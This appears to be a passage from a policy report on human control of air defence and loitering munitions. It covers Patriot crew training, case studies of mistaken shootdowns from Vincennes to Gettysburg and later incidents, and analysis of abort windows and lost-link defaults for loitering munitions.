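The crew should hold fire in the first two versions and shoot in the third. Without the third, a crew could pass by never firing. A crew might also hold fire only because it was too slow, so evaluators should record what it checked as well as what it decided, and ask for its reasons before revealing the answer. They could also run the exercise in automatic mode to see whether the crew remembers that it has to act to prevent a launch.

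Evaluators would learn very little from one run, since a crew that judges correctly 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing it. Suppose a crew faces six real missiles and six false ones, and has to get at least five of each right. If the runs are independent, a crew that is right 90% of the time will pass about 78% of the time. A crew that is right 70% of the time will pass about 18% of the time, one that guesses will pass about 1% of the time, and one that always fires or never fires will always fail.

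At the outside team's pace, 12 short runs would take three or four days, so trainers could include the two-hour wait in only a few of them. Trainers would also have to vary the details so crews did not recognize the scenario. If half of the alarms were false, crews could learn to distrust the computer too much, so they would need exercises with large salvos in which nearly every alarm is real.

### Obstacles

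Patriot crews do not stay together for long. Hawley found that soldiers left hands-on air battle jobs before they became truly proficient. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of the turnover in the 2000s, but ordinary transfers and the Army's personnel system caused much of it. If each member of a three-person crew stays for two years and their departures are evenly spaced, the crew loses someone every eight months, which is less than the roughly nine months the battalion's programme allowed for reaching Table XII.

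Longer assignments would help, but they would probably require changes to how the Army manages careers. Training in crew coordination may be easier to introduce. Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which such training worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. The training teaches people to share information, back each other up and divide the work, so a new member can fit in sooner. It would not replace the technical knowledge lost when an experienced operator leaves.

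Simulators do not have to copy every detail of the real equipment. Hawley argues that how instructors use them often matters more than how realistic they are, and the desktop trainer held soldiers' attention without simulating Patriot's classified capabilities. Making the simulated computer's mistakes realistic is more important. For this, developers have to test the real system until it fails and tell instructors what they find. Units' reports of false tracks would also help.

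According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time when deployed but rarely do long watches at home, so it is difficult to practise vigilance before they go. Soldiers also reported that they learned much of what they knew about the system during deployments, when they finally had the time and access to study it. Some crews may therefore understand Patriot best near the end of a deployment, after months of being responsible for it. Preparing for a particular mission can also narrow the training. Graves and colleagues found that restrictive rules of engagement often turned decisions into fixed procedures or requests to headquarters.

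The person in charge may also know less than the people they command. Of the three basic courses, the lieutenants' was the shortest, and it gave only an introduction to Patriot, because most new lieutenants went to other kinds of unit. A lieutenant could therefore have authority over an assistant who had spent longer learning the system. Israel avoids this by choosing officers from among experienced assistants. The US Army could get some of the same benefit by putting more warrant officers in charge of crews, though it also needs them for maintenance and training.

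More senior commanders can create a bigger risk, because they may decide when a battery uses automatic mode. Anyone with that authority should have to do the false-track exercise with a crew, to learn how the system can fail and how much a crew can realistically check in 25 seconds.

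## Other mistaken air defence shootdowns, 1988 to 2026

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado in 2003 probably had to approve the shot, and did. A person also decided to fire in the three best-documented mistaken shootdowns by other air defence systems since 1988, which suggests that a human decision to fire is not a sufficient safeguard. One captain had faulty equipment, another received a wrong report of what the equipment showed, and a third person fired without permission.

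### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the carrier group.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, according to the Navy investigation cited in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted two because the East Coast was short of oilers, which refuel other ships at sea. A strike group official told investigators there had been no time to find out that something did not work and try another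 way, according to Air Force Times.

The ship's equipment was also unreliable. The Indian defence think tank CAPSS (2026) reports that Gettysburg deployed with known faults in its IFF, in Link 16 (the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions), and in a system that pools radar data between ships. Sailors told investigators that outdated IFF information stayed on the screen, some replies did not appear, and others did not match the pooled radar tracks.

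On 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had no part in planning the strike. Members of the watch team in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat, did not understand how or when the jets would return. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and the air wing reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

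The watch team changed over as the jets headed back to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the group's early-warning aircraft had trouble with its radar. The returning Super Hornets appeared on the screens as unknown tracks.

People aboard Gettysburg also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so the jets returning to land on the carrier looked like enemy aircraft approaching it. This belief made the missing IFF replies seem like much stronger evidence than they were.

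At 11:25 p.m. GMT, in the early hours of 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired a missile at a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's crew first assumed that the missile was chasing a Houthi drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire. All the aircrew survived.

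The published accounts do not give the ship's Aegis mode, but they describe both shots as the captain's decision.

### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's military lawyer was the first person at its headquarters to notice a problem, seeing friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled an anti-ship missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising operations for the group, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both accounts could be true if the calls came from people who had no authority to stop the cruiser.

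The shots were only a minute apart, so even a prompt order from the headquarters would have had to reach the ship quickly. To stop a missile already in flight, the order would also have had to be "hold fire", not "cease fire". The Washington Times reported that the second missile deactivated before impact, but no public account attributes this to anyone on the ship.

The investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). It also found that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide "forceful backup". This is the Navy's term for the duty to speak up, and keep speaking up, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

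### The finding against the captain

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the captain. The captain had "low situational awareness", and the team was unable to restore it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on what the ship's technology showed them.

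The captain had the authority to hold fire and, if the investigators are right, enough time to find out more, so the dispute is about what the captain knew or could have known. The investigators thought the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. That seems fair for the IFF system, which had been failing for weeks. An air defence commander who knows that replies may not appear should treat a missing reply as almost no evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

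But the captain had not chosen the shortened exercise or the weeks away from the carrier, and the investigation acknowledged that earlier decisions beyond the captain's control had constrained the choice. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. He had more time to act on that risk than anyone in the combat information centre did.

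The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction, or with the money the Navy later spent on repairs. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists only a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention that the IFF failed.

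### Software fixes and 15 initiatives

The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Crews on other ships had therefore been making similar decisions with the same equipment weakness.

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to ensure that future training includes lessons from accidents. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

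The software fixes should make it less likely that a friendly jet appears as an unknown track. A new watch team might still not know that the IFF had failed again, so the display needs a clear warning and the handover needs to cover the state of the equipment. The Navy has not published enough about the 15 initiatives to show whether they cover this. A training centre can do little about a shortage of oilers or a cruiser's long absence from its group. Fleet commanders could refuse to put a ship in charge of air defence until its crew has practised with the aircraft they are supposed to recognize, but the commanders would then need another ship to do the job.

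### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet, while a crew member in the combat information centre was reporting that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might.

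The crew had also linked the airliner to an IFF reply that it associated with F-14s, but the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. An operator had probably left the equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on, and it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

Once people in the room expected an F-14, they seem to have misread or misremembered figures that did not fit. The investigation called this "scenario fulfillment". The displays made this error easier to make because the large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

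The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, slightly more than the crew had in the earlier worked example of an aircraft at long range. The captain told the regional task force commander about the plan to engage, and the commander agreed but said to warn the aircraft first. The ship sent several warnings, but some were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the others did not identify the airliner clearly enough for its pilots to know the warnings were meant for them.

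Several human checks were in place, but most of them relied on the same mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14. The task force commander agreed to the attack because Vincennes had reported the aircraft as an F-14. One officer aboard the ship suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark but did not resolve the doubt before firing.

More reliable IFF would probably have helped the crew of Gettysburg. On Vincennes, the computer already had the aircraft's correct altitude and civilian code, so the crew needed a better display and someone whose job was to challenge the belief that it was an F-14. Automatic fire might not have been safer, since a computer that used the crew's hostile label would have repeated the crew's mistake.

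### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It prepared for American retaliation but did not close its airspace. A few hours later, an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps crew operating a Tor, a short-range mobile air defence system, fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died.

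According to the 2021 final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved the Tor and failed to realign it properly. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required permission to fire. The operator received no reply but fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later.

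The operator needed permission from a higher level to fire. This rule was stricter than US doctrine, under which a battery commander who loses contact takes full responsibility for firing. But the Tor could launch without permission, so the rule worked only if an operator who thought a cruise missile was seconds away was willing to wait for an answer. A technical lock that required a code from headquarters would have prevented the launch, but it would also have disabled the battery whenever an enemy jammed its communications.

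This account comes from the state that shot the airliner down, and it puts most of the blame on a junior crew. In 2021 a forensic team set up by Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it faulted Iran for leaving much of its explanation unsupported and for keeping the airspace open. The airspace decision is perhaps the most important part of the case, because officials had hours to consider it and closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even from a misaligned radar and an operator who broke the rules.

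### Flights 17 and 8243

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian air defence brigade and the launch site to farmland that Russian-backed separatists controlled. They did not publicly establish who was in the crew, who ordered the shot or what the crew thought it was shooting at. They found evidence of only the launcher. A Buk launcher can find and engage a target by itself, but it normally works with a separate search radar and command vehicle that give a fuller picture of the airspace.

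Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was severely damaged on 25 December 2024 while trying to land at Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft and said they had been meant for a drone. It is not publicly known which firing mode was used or who gave the order.

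Neither case is good evidence about how well people supervise automated weapons, because it is unclear what the software did or what anyone saw on a screen. But in both cases, a civil aviation authority could have kept the airliner away from the fighting.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

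The phrase suggests a missile battery on the ground, and many people read it that way. An article in New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about Patriot's software. It mentioned a report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, but said the consensus was that a Patriot was.

The evidence that a fighter was responsible is now stronger. Three Wall Street Journal sources familiar with initial reports blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). The damage to one F-15E was more consistent with a small missile fired from behind than with a large one launched from the ground. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a later video that seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, but nobody has authenticated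 the video.

Air Data News reported that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry had confirmed which aircraft or weapon was involved, and no official finding appears to have settled the question since. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted all three jets as losses to friendly fire, though this does not establish which weapon was used.

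There is even less evidence about who authorized the shots. The pilot who fired may have acted alone, or a controller on the ground may have directed the pilot towards the F-15Es and called them hostile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that they could understand one mistaken launch but not three, and that the only explanation that came to mind was an error by a controller, which was itself "bordering on implausible".

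If the fighter account is right, a person close enough to see the aircraft pressed the trigger three times, and no automated battery misled its crew. Two US Air Force F-15 pilots made a similar mistake over Iraq in 1994, when they shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after looking at them, killing 26 people. For now, the incident supports no conclusion about automation, but if a Patriot turns out to have fired, the battery's mode and settings and the crew's orders will matter.

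### The F-16 and a new term

In the most recent loss, on 4 December 2026, another US aircraft hit an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area, and the pilot ejected safely (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). This case does not involve a ground or ship-based air defence system either. The investigation is still under way.

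CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting". The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, then announced that the department would use this term instead of "friendly fire" whenever friendly units engage US or allied forces. The new term is less clear, since readers could easily think it includes attacks on the wrong enemy building. It also makes it harder to count old and new incidents together, because a search for one term will miss reports that use only the other.

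### The cases side by side

| Case | Mode | Who authorized fire | What the human knew | Time available | Which safeguard failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human decision | Captain, with the task force commander's agreement | Had reports of a descending F-14; Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft | 3 min 40 s | Crew's reading of the display; challenge to the label |
| Flight 17, 2014 | Not public | Not public | Not public; launcher apparently on its own | Not public | Airspace stayed open at the airliner's height |
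| Flight 752, 2020 | Human decision, on Iran's account | Operator, without permission | Target's direction was wrong; command centre had not replied | Under a minute | Alignment check; permission rule; airspace closure |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Human decision; Aegis mode not public | Captain | Unknown tracks; team unaware of IFF fault and believed friendly jets had landed | Enough, according to investigators | IFF; watch handover; backup from the crew and strike group |
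| Flight 8243, 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public; drones were attacking nearby | Not public | Separation of airliners from air defence fire |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Probably a pilot's trigger press; unconfirmed | Not public | Not public | Not public | Identification; cause not public |

The Vincennes, flight 752 and Gettysburg cases show that a human decision to fire is not a sufficient safeguard. More time did not reliably help, because two of the three decision-makers had minutes and still relied on false information. Asking more people did not help much when they all relied on the same label. The safeguards most likely to have worked did not depend on the person firing: closed airspace, a working IFF, or a colleague with different information who could stop the shot.

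### The decisions nobody publishes

These cases cannot show how often human decisions fail, because correct decisions get less publicity. A mistaken shootdown leaves wreckage and often leads to a public investigation. A correct interception usually gets a line in a press release, and the public will probably never hear about an operator who decides not to fire at a doubtful track.

In the Gettysburg case, the apparent error rate depends heavily on the comparison used. Around the time of the shootdown, the strike group destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If Gettysburg's two mistaken shots are added to those four successes, a third of the engagements were errors. According to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had by then tried to attack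 Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and two mistaken shots are about 1% of that total. Neither figure is a true error rate. The first covers a single night that people examine because something went wrong, and the second is based on enemy attacks, not American decisions to fire.

Some failures become public only by luck. Business Insider reported that a German warship mistakenly fired at a US Reaper drone in February 2024, but a technical malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it. The public knows about the third jet that Gettysburg targeted only because the ship had fired at two others. If the crew had stopped before the first launch, there would probably have been no public investigation.

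The missing cases also make it impossible to compare human approval with automatic fire. Suppose one fleet gets 100 false alarms in a year and its crews reject 95 of them, while another gets five and its crews reject none. Both fleets shoot down five friendly aircraft, so their published records look the same, even though crews in the first fleet prevented 95 mistakes. An outsider could tell the fleets apart only by knowing which shots crews considered and rejected. The Senate committee's proposed repository of near misses could collect those cases, but only if crews have to report them and can do so without being penalised.

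## Human authorization and abort control in loitering munitions

In most of the mistaken shootdowns, someone misjudged a symbol on a screen. The operator of a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target, often watches live video instead. They may have half an hour to look, and can usually call off the attack after the dive has begun. Few weapons seem better suited to making one person properly responsible for a strike. But with some designs the operator has no role after launch, and with the others, calling off an attack depends on a radio link and on the operator noticing a mistake early enough.

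### Between a missile and a reusable drone

A homing missile also steers itself, but its crew normally fires it at a known target, and it can search only briefly and over a small area. A soldier can launch a loitering munition before anyone has found a target. An armed drone such as the American Reaper can search for much longer, but it carries its missiles under its wings and flies home afterwards, whereas a loitering munition has the warhead inside its body and destroys itself when it attacks.

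A small loitering munition is also much cheaper than a Reaper drone. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, put some Reapers at about $32 million each and the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, at probably around $50,000. An infantry platoon can therefore have its own, so the person deciding whether to strike may be much more junior than a Reaper crew's commander.

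A Reaper crew that decides not to fire can bring its missiles back. Some loitering munitions can also land if the operator finds no target, but others cannot be recovered after launch.

### Five decisions

A person can authorize or stop a loitering munition at up to five points:

- *Launch.* Someone permits the munition to take off. If it has a working video link, this settles very little about whom it will hit.
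- *Search area.* Someone sets where it will fly and wait. With a link, the operator can move it later.
- *Target choice.* The operator picks an object on the video, or someone has already described a class of objects before launch.
- *Commitment.* Someone orders the dive. An operator might have the munition follow a truck for ten minutes before doing this.
- *Abort.* The operator calls off the dive, which makers often call a wave-off.

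People who make the later decisions usually know more about the target but have less time. The person authorizing a launch has plenty of time but may not yet have a target, while the person deciding whether to abort sees the target up close and has only a few seconds to act.

### Who picks the target

The Switchblade family, made by the American company AeroVironment, is video-guided. The operator watches the camera feed on a tablet and taps the target. An onboard computer then keeps the aircraft pointed at the target, even if it moves, so the operator does not steer by hand. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2025) lists a wave-off, or abort, for each Switchblade model, along with the ability to "recommit", meaning to attack again afterwards.

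By contrast, the crew of the Israeli Harpy programs a loitering area and the radio frequencies of target radars before launch, and the munition then dives on a matching radar without further human approval. If the radar switches off, the munition can return to circling, so the enemy's radar crew may have more power to abort the attack than the crew that launched it. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in *HARPY NG* (2025). According to Bode and Watts, the company developed in the early 2000s a data link for choosing targets remotely, but it is not publicly known how each customer uses its Harpys.

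Harop, a later munition from the same company, has a camera and a two-way link to an operator in a control shelter. It flies itself to a holding area and can search for up to nine hours. The operator then chooses a target on the video, orders the attack and can abort it, according to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025). Airforce Technology, a trade site, also describes an anti-radar homing mode, though the brochure lists only the camera seeker. If an anti-radar mode is in service, the use of a Harop does not establish that a person chose the target.

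A munition with image recognition compares its camera images with stored descriptions of targets such as tanks. The software might draw a box around a vehicle and wait for the operator to approve an attack, or it might attack without approval. AeroVironment's Switchblade 400 has onboard detection, classification and target recognition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* (2026). An operator could still approve every target on a munition with these functions, but they are also most of what it would need to attack without approval.

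| | Switchblade | Harpy | Harop with operator link | Munition with image recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Operator, who can change it in flight | Crew, before launch | Operator, who can change it in flight | Operator or planner |
| Target | Operator picks it on video | Seeker finds any radar that matches | Operator picks it on video | Operator approves a suggestion, or software picks from a class |
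| Commitment | Operator | Software | Operator | Operator or software |
| Abort | Operator, while the link works | Automatic if the radar goes quiet | Operator, while the link works | Operator, if there is a link and someone is watching |

The last column is the least settled, because a change in settings or software might move the choice of target from a person to the machine. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sensibly requires the display to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. An operator who thinks the box on the screen is a suggestion, when it marks the next target, is in much the same position as the tactical director in 2003.

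### Claims and observed behaviour

Most public information about these controls comes from the companies that sell the weapons. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers or other sources reported an abort function for most of them. At least eight also seemed to have some kind of target recognition software. They could not establish which functions soldiers use in combat, because the rules of engagement are not public and nobody can tell from the wreckage which mode was on.

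The word "autonomous" is especially unreliable in marketing. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous and, in the same sentence, describes its targets as "operator-designated". All 24 munitions could navigate by themselves to some extent, and a company may mean only this when it calls a munition autonomous.

Makers also change how they describe their weapons. In 2018 the Turkish company STM promoted its Kargu-2 with a video that advertised autonomous fire-and-forget attacks on entered coordinates and appeared to show the munition identifying a pickup truck. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that forces in Libya had used it without an operator's control. STM's later material describes the navigation as autonomous and the strike as "fully performed by the operator". The brochures don't show whether the company changed the product, corrected an exaggeration or started playing down a function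 it still offers.

Some companies offer both human-controlled and autonomous operation. IAI advertises a munition with a camera and a radar seeker that can work with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously "as an option". Whether a human authorizes an attack with that weapon depends more on the buyer's orders and settings than on the model.

The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1* describes a test off California in which an operator in a Marine Corps helicopter had a Hero 400EC munition lock on to floating hulks and metal boxes, begin its final attack and break off before impact. The crew did this repeatedly, which is good direct evidence that the abort function works as the maker claims. But the operator had planned to abort, so the test gives little indication of how well someone would respond if a child ran into view.

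### The abort window

The time available for an abort is roughly:

*distance to target ÷ speed − video delay − human reaction time*

Suppose the video reaches the operator half a second late and the operator needs another 1.5 seconds to react. Both numbers are assumptions. AeroVironment gives its larger Switchblades a sprint speed of 185 km/h, or about 51 metres per second. Al Jundi's *Israel unveils new version of the Harop suicide drone* gives Harop a top speed of 417 km/h, about 116 metres per second. Actual dive speeds may differ.

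| | 500 m from target | 100 m from target |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Switchblade: time to impact | 9.7 s | 1.9 s |
| **Left for an abort** | **7.7 s** | **None** |
| Harop: time to impact | 4.3 s | 0.9 s |
| **Left for an abort** | **2.3 s** | **None** |

Under these assumptions, the operator can no longer press the abort button in time to prevent impact once the Switchblade is within about 100 metres of its target, or the Harop within about 230 metres.

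A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is also optimistic. It might be enough for an operator waiting for one obvious sign, but working out whether the person beside a truck is a soldier or a farmer could easily take five seconds. The munition then needs perhaps another second to receive the command and pull up. With the video delay, the total is 6.5 seconds, so the last useful moment would come about 330 metres out for the Switchblade and 750 metres out for Harop.

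The operator has the most time to abort when the munition is far from the target, but that is also when the camera shows the least detail. Suppose the image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers ten degrees. A person half a metre wide fills about six pixels at 500 metres and 29 at 100 metres. At six pixels the operator might see that someone is there. At 29 they might see what the person is carrying, but by then it is too late to abort. Zooming in shows more detail but narrows the view, so the operator is less likely to notice someone approaching from the side.

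People can also move into danger after it is too late to abort. In two seconds, a running child covers about eight metres and a car at 50 km/h about 28. An operator who wants to avoid hitting passers-by therefore has to look well beyond the target before committing to the strike.

IAI said its Mini Harpy gave operators "control up to the last moment", including the ability to stop an attack at any stage, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. A radio command may be able to stop the attack until just before impact, but the operator would have to decide to send it several seconds earlier.

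The crew of an older weapon such as a mortar has no video and cannot call back a shell after firing. Even a Switchblade operator who loses control for the last two seconds has had far more opportunity than that crew to avoid a mistake, provided the operator used the earlier minutes to watch the video.

Operators also have to be willing to abort. With 30 minutes of battery left, the munition can circle and try again, but aborting with two minutes left and no way to land probably means losing both the munition and the chance to hit the target. There seem to be no public figures on whether operators abort less often late in a flight.

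Giving one person several munitions reduces the time further. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can effectively control ten of its Warmates in a coordinated attack. If ten munitions dived together at the Switchblade's speed from 500 metres, the operator would have less than a second for each. A Patriot operator facing a salvo has the same difficulty, but here the operator's own side chose how many munitions would arrive at once.

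### When the radio link fails

Jamming, distance, hills or buildings can cut the operator's link to the munition. The link is particularly likely to fail near the target, where the enemy has the most reason to place a jammer and the munition is flying lowest.

Even over flat ground, the Earth's curvature can block the signal. A common approximation puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* lists a basic range of more than 40 kilometres for the munition. At 40 kilometres, with the operator's antenna two metres above the ground, the munition would drop below the radio horizon at a height of about 70 metres. In a 45-degree dive, it would then be nearly 100 metres from the target. A relay aircraft or a closer control station would avoid this. Without one, an operator at long range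 could lose contact at about the point where aborting becomes impossible anyway.

Somebody has to decide beforehand what the munition will do without a link.

| Default | What happens | Who decided the outcome | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, target already chosen | It completes the attack | The operator, from the last picture they saw | Nobody can abort |
| Continue, no target chosen | It searches and attacks whatever matches | Whoever set the criteria and allowed this mode | Nobody sees the target first |
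| Loiter | It circles and waits for the link | Nobody yet | It needs another default before the battery runs out |
| Return | It flies to a set point | Whoever chose the default and the point | It brings a live warhead back towards friendly troops |
| Self-destruct | It explodes or crashes | Whoever chose the default, though the time of the failure may determine the place | It can hurt people below, and the enemy can defeat it with a jammer |

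The operator at the tablet may not have chosen any of these. The manufacturer might set a default, the unit's procedures might require a particular setting, or a mission planner might select one for a single flight. For the second row in particular, blaming the operator for the choice of target would make little sense unless they also set the criteria.

Even among drones that are not loitering munitions, the default response to losing contact with the operator can vary widely. A Skydio drone waits for a period that its operator can set, continuing any automated task, and then returns. The DeltaQuad Evo, a tactical drone, continues its planned mission by default because users expect to lose contact when they fly it with its stealth switch on, according to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a weapon that has to get past jammers.

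AeroVironment lists modes of this kind for one of its larger munitions. "Radio Silent" lets it operate without a control link before and after launch, and "Bomb-on-Coordinate" lets it attack a location without communications. In the coordinate mode, a person has clearly made the decision to attack, but has chosen a location rather than a specific target. If an enemy vehicle leaves that location and a bus stops there, nobody can intervene. The munition can also enforce a geographical boundary, which limits where a mistake can happen but doesn't prevent mistakes inside the boundary.

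Directive 3000.09 does not set a single default for munitions without a communications link. A weapon that cannot keep within its commander's limits must stop or get input from the operator, so one without a link must stop. If it is still within those limits, the directive seems to allow it to continue.

A reasonable default for a lost link would depend on the stage of the attack. A Switchblade that loses its link 80 metres from a chosen target could reasonably continue, because the operator could no longer have stopped it. If the link fails at 500 metres, continuing takes away almost eight seconds in which the operator could have aborted. If it fails before anyone has chosen a target, the munition could wait a minute for the link to return and, if it doesn't, fly to an empty area and destroy itself.

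The military objection is that an enemy could then protect a tank by putting a jammer on it. This objection is serious and explains much of the interest in autonomy. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has said more autonomy will make electronic countermeasures less effective against the company's munitions. A commander can accept that argument for a tank in an empty field and reject it for one in a town, but only if the unit can change the default before launch.

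Losing the link can also leave gaps in the record, because the munition destroys itself and the control station may have no video of the last seconds. An investigator would then need the launch settings, the target criteria and the last picture received, so the unit should save them for every flight.

### A target that appears 20 minutes later

When an operator selects the target on video, authorization at launch does not have to cover that target, because the operator can launch the munition and choose the target perhaps 20 minutes later. Whether launch authorization covers the target matters for Harpy, and for any munition whose software may attack whatever matches a description.

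In those cases, the person who launches the munition approves a target description, an area and a period of time. Whether that approval reasonably covers a later target depends on whether they could have foreseen that it would match. A radar operating on a particular air defence frequency is a fairly narrow description, though a civilian radar might transmit on an overlapping one. The seeker also cannot detect whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital. "Truck" is far too broad a description in most inhabited places, because civilian trucks would match it too.

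Any target description becomes less safe the longer the munition searches. Suppose an operator finds no civilian vehicles in the search area at launch that the software would mistake for targets, but one enters at random about once an hour. The chance that at least one has entered is 8% after five minutes, 28% after 20 minutes and 49% after 40. Over Harop's nine-hour flight time, it is practically certain. Checking the surrounding roads as well would help only for a short while, because a car at 50 km/h can travel 17 kilometres in 20 minutes.

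Defenders of launch consent can reply that soldiers have always accepted some of this risk, since an artillery shell may hit people who arrive after it is fired. But the risk with artillery is more limited, because a shell lands within a minute or two, near a point the crew chose.

Bode and Watts want states to keep direct human assessment of each target and to limit how long, how widely and in what surroundings these weapons operate. The limits seem right even if one rejects the demand for human assessment of each target. Consent at launch can plausibly cover an enemy radar that switches on 20 minutes later in an area without civilians, but not a vehicle that software picks out in a town, because the person who launched the munition had no good reason to believe that only enemy vehicles would match the target profile. In either case, the munition should stop searching for targets when its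 authorization expires.

### Operator training and the rank that approves a launch

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) sets unusually detailed training requirements for operators of attack drones, which are small drones that can deliver a lethal payload. An operator first completes 20 hours on a simulator and a ten-day basic course, then takes a 15-day attack course. The two courses total 200 hours, compared with the 20 weeks that enlisted Patriot operators spent in school.

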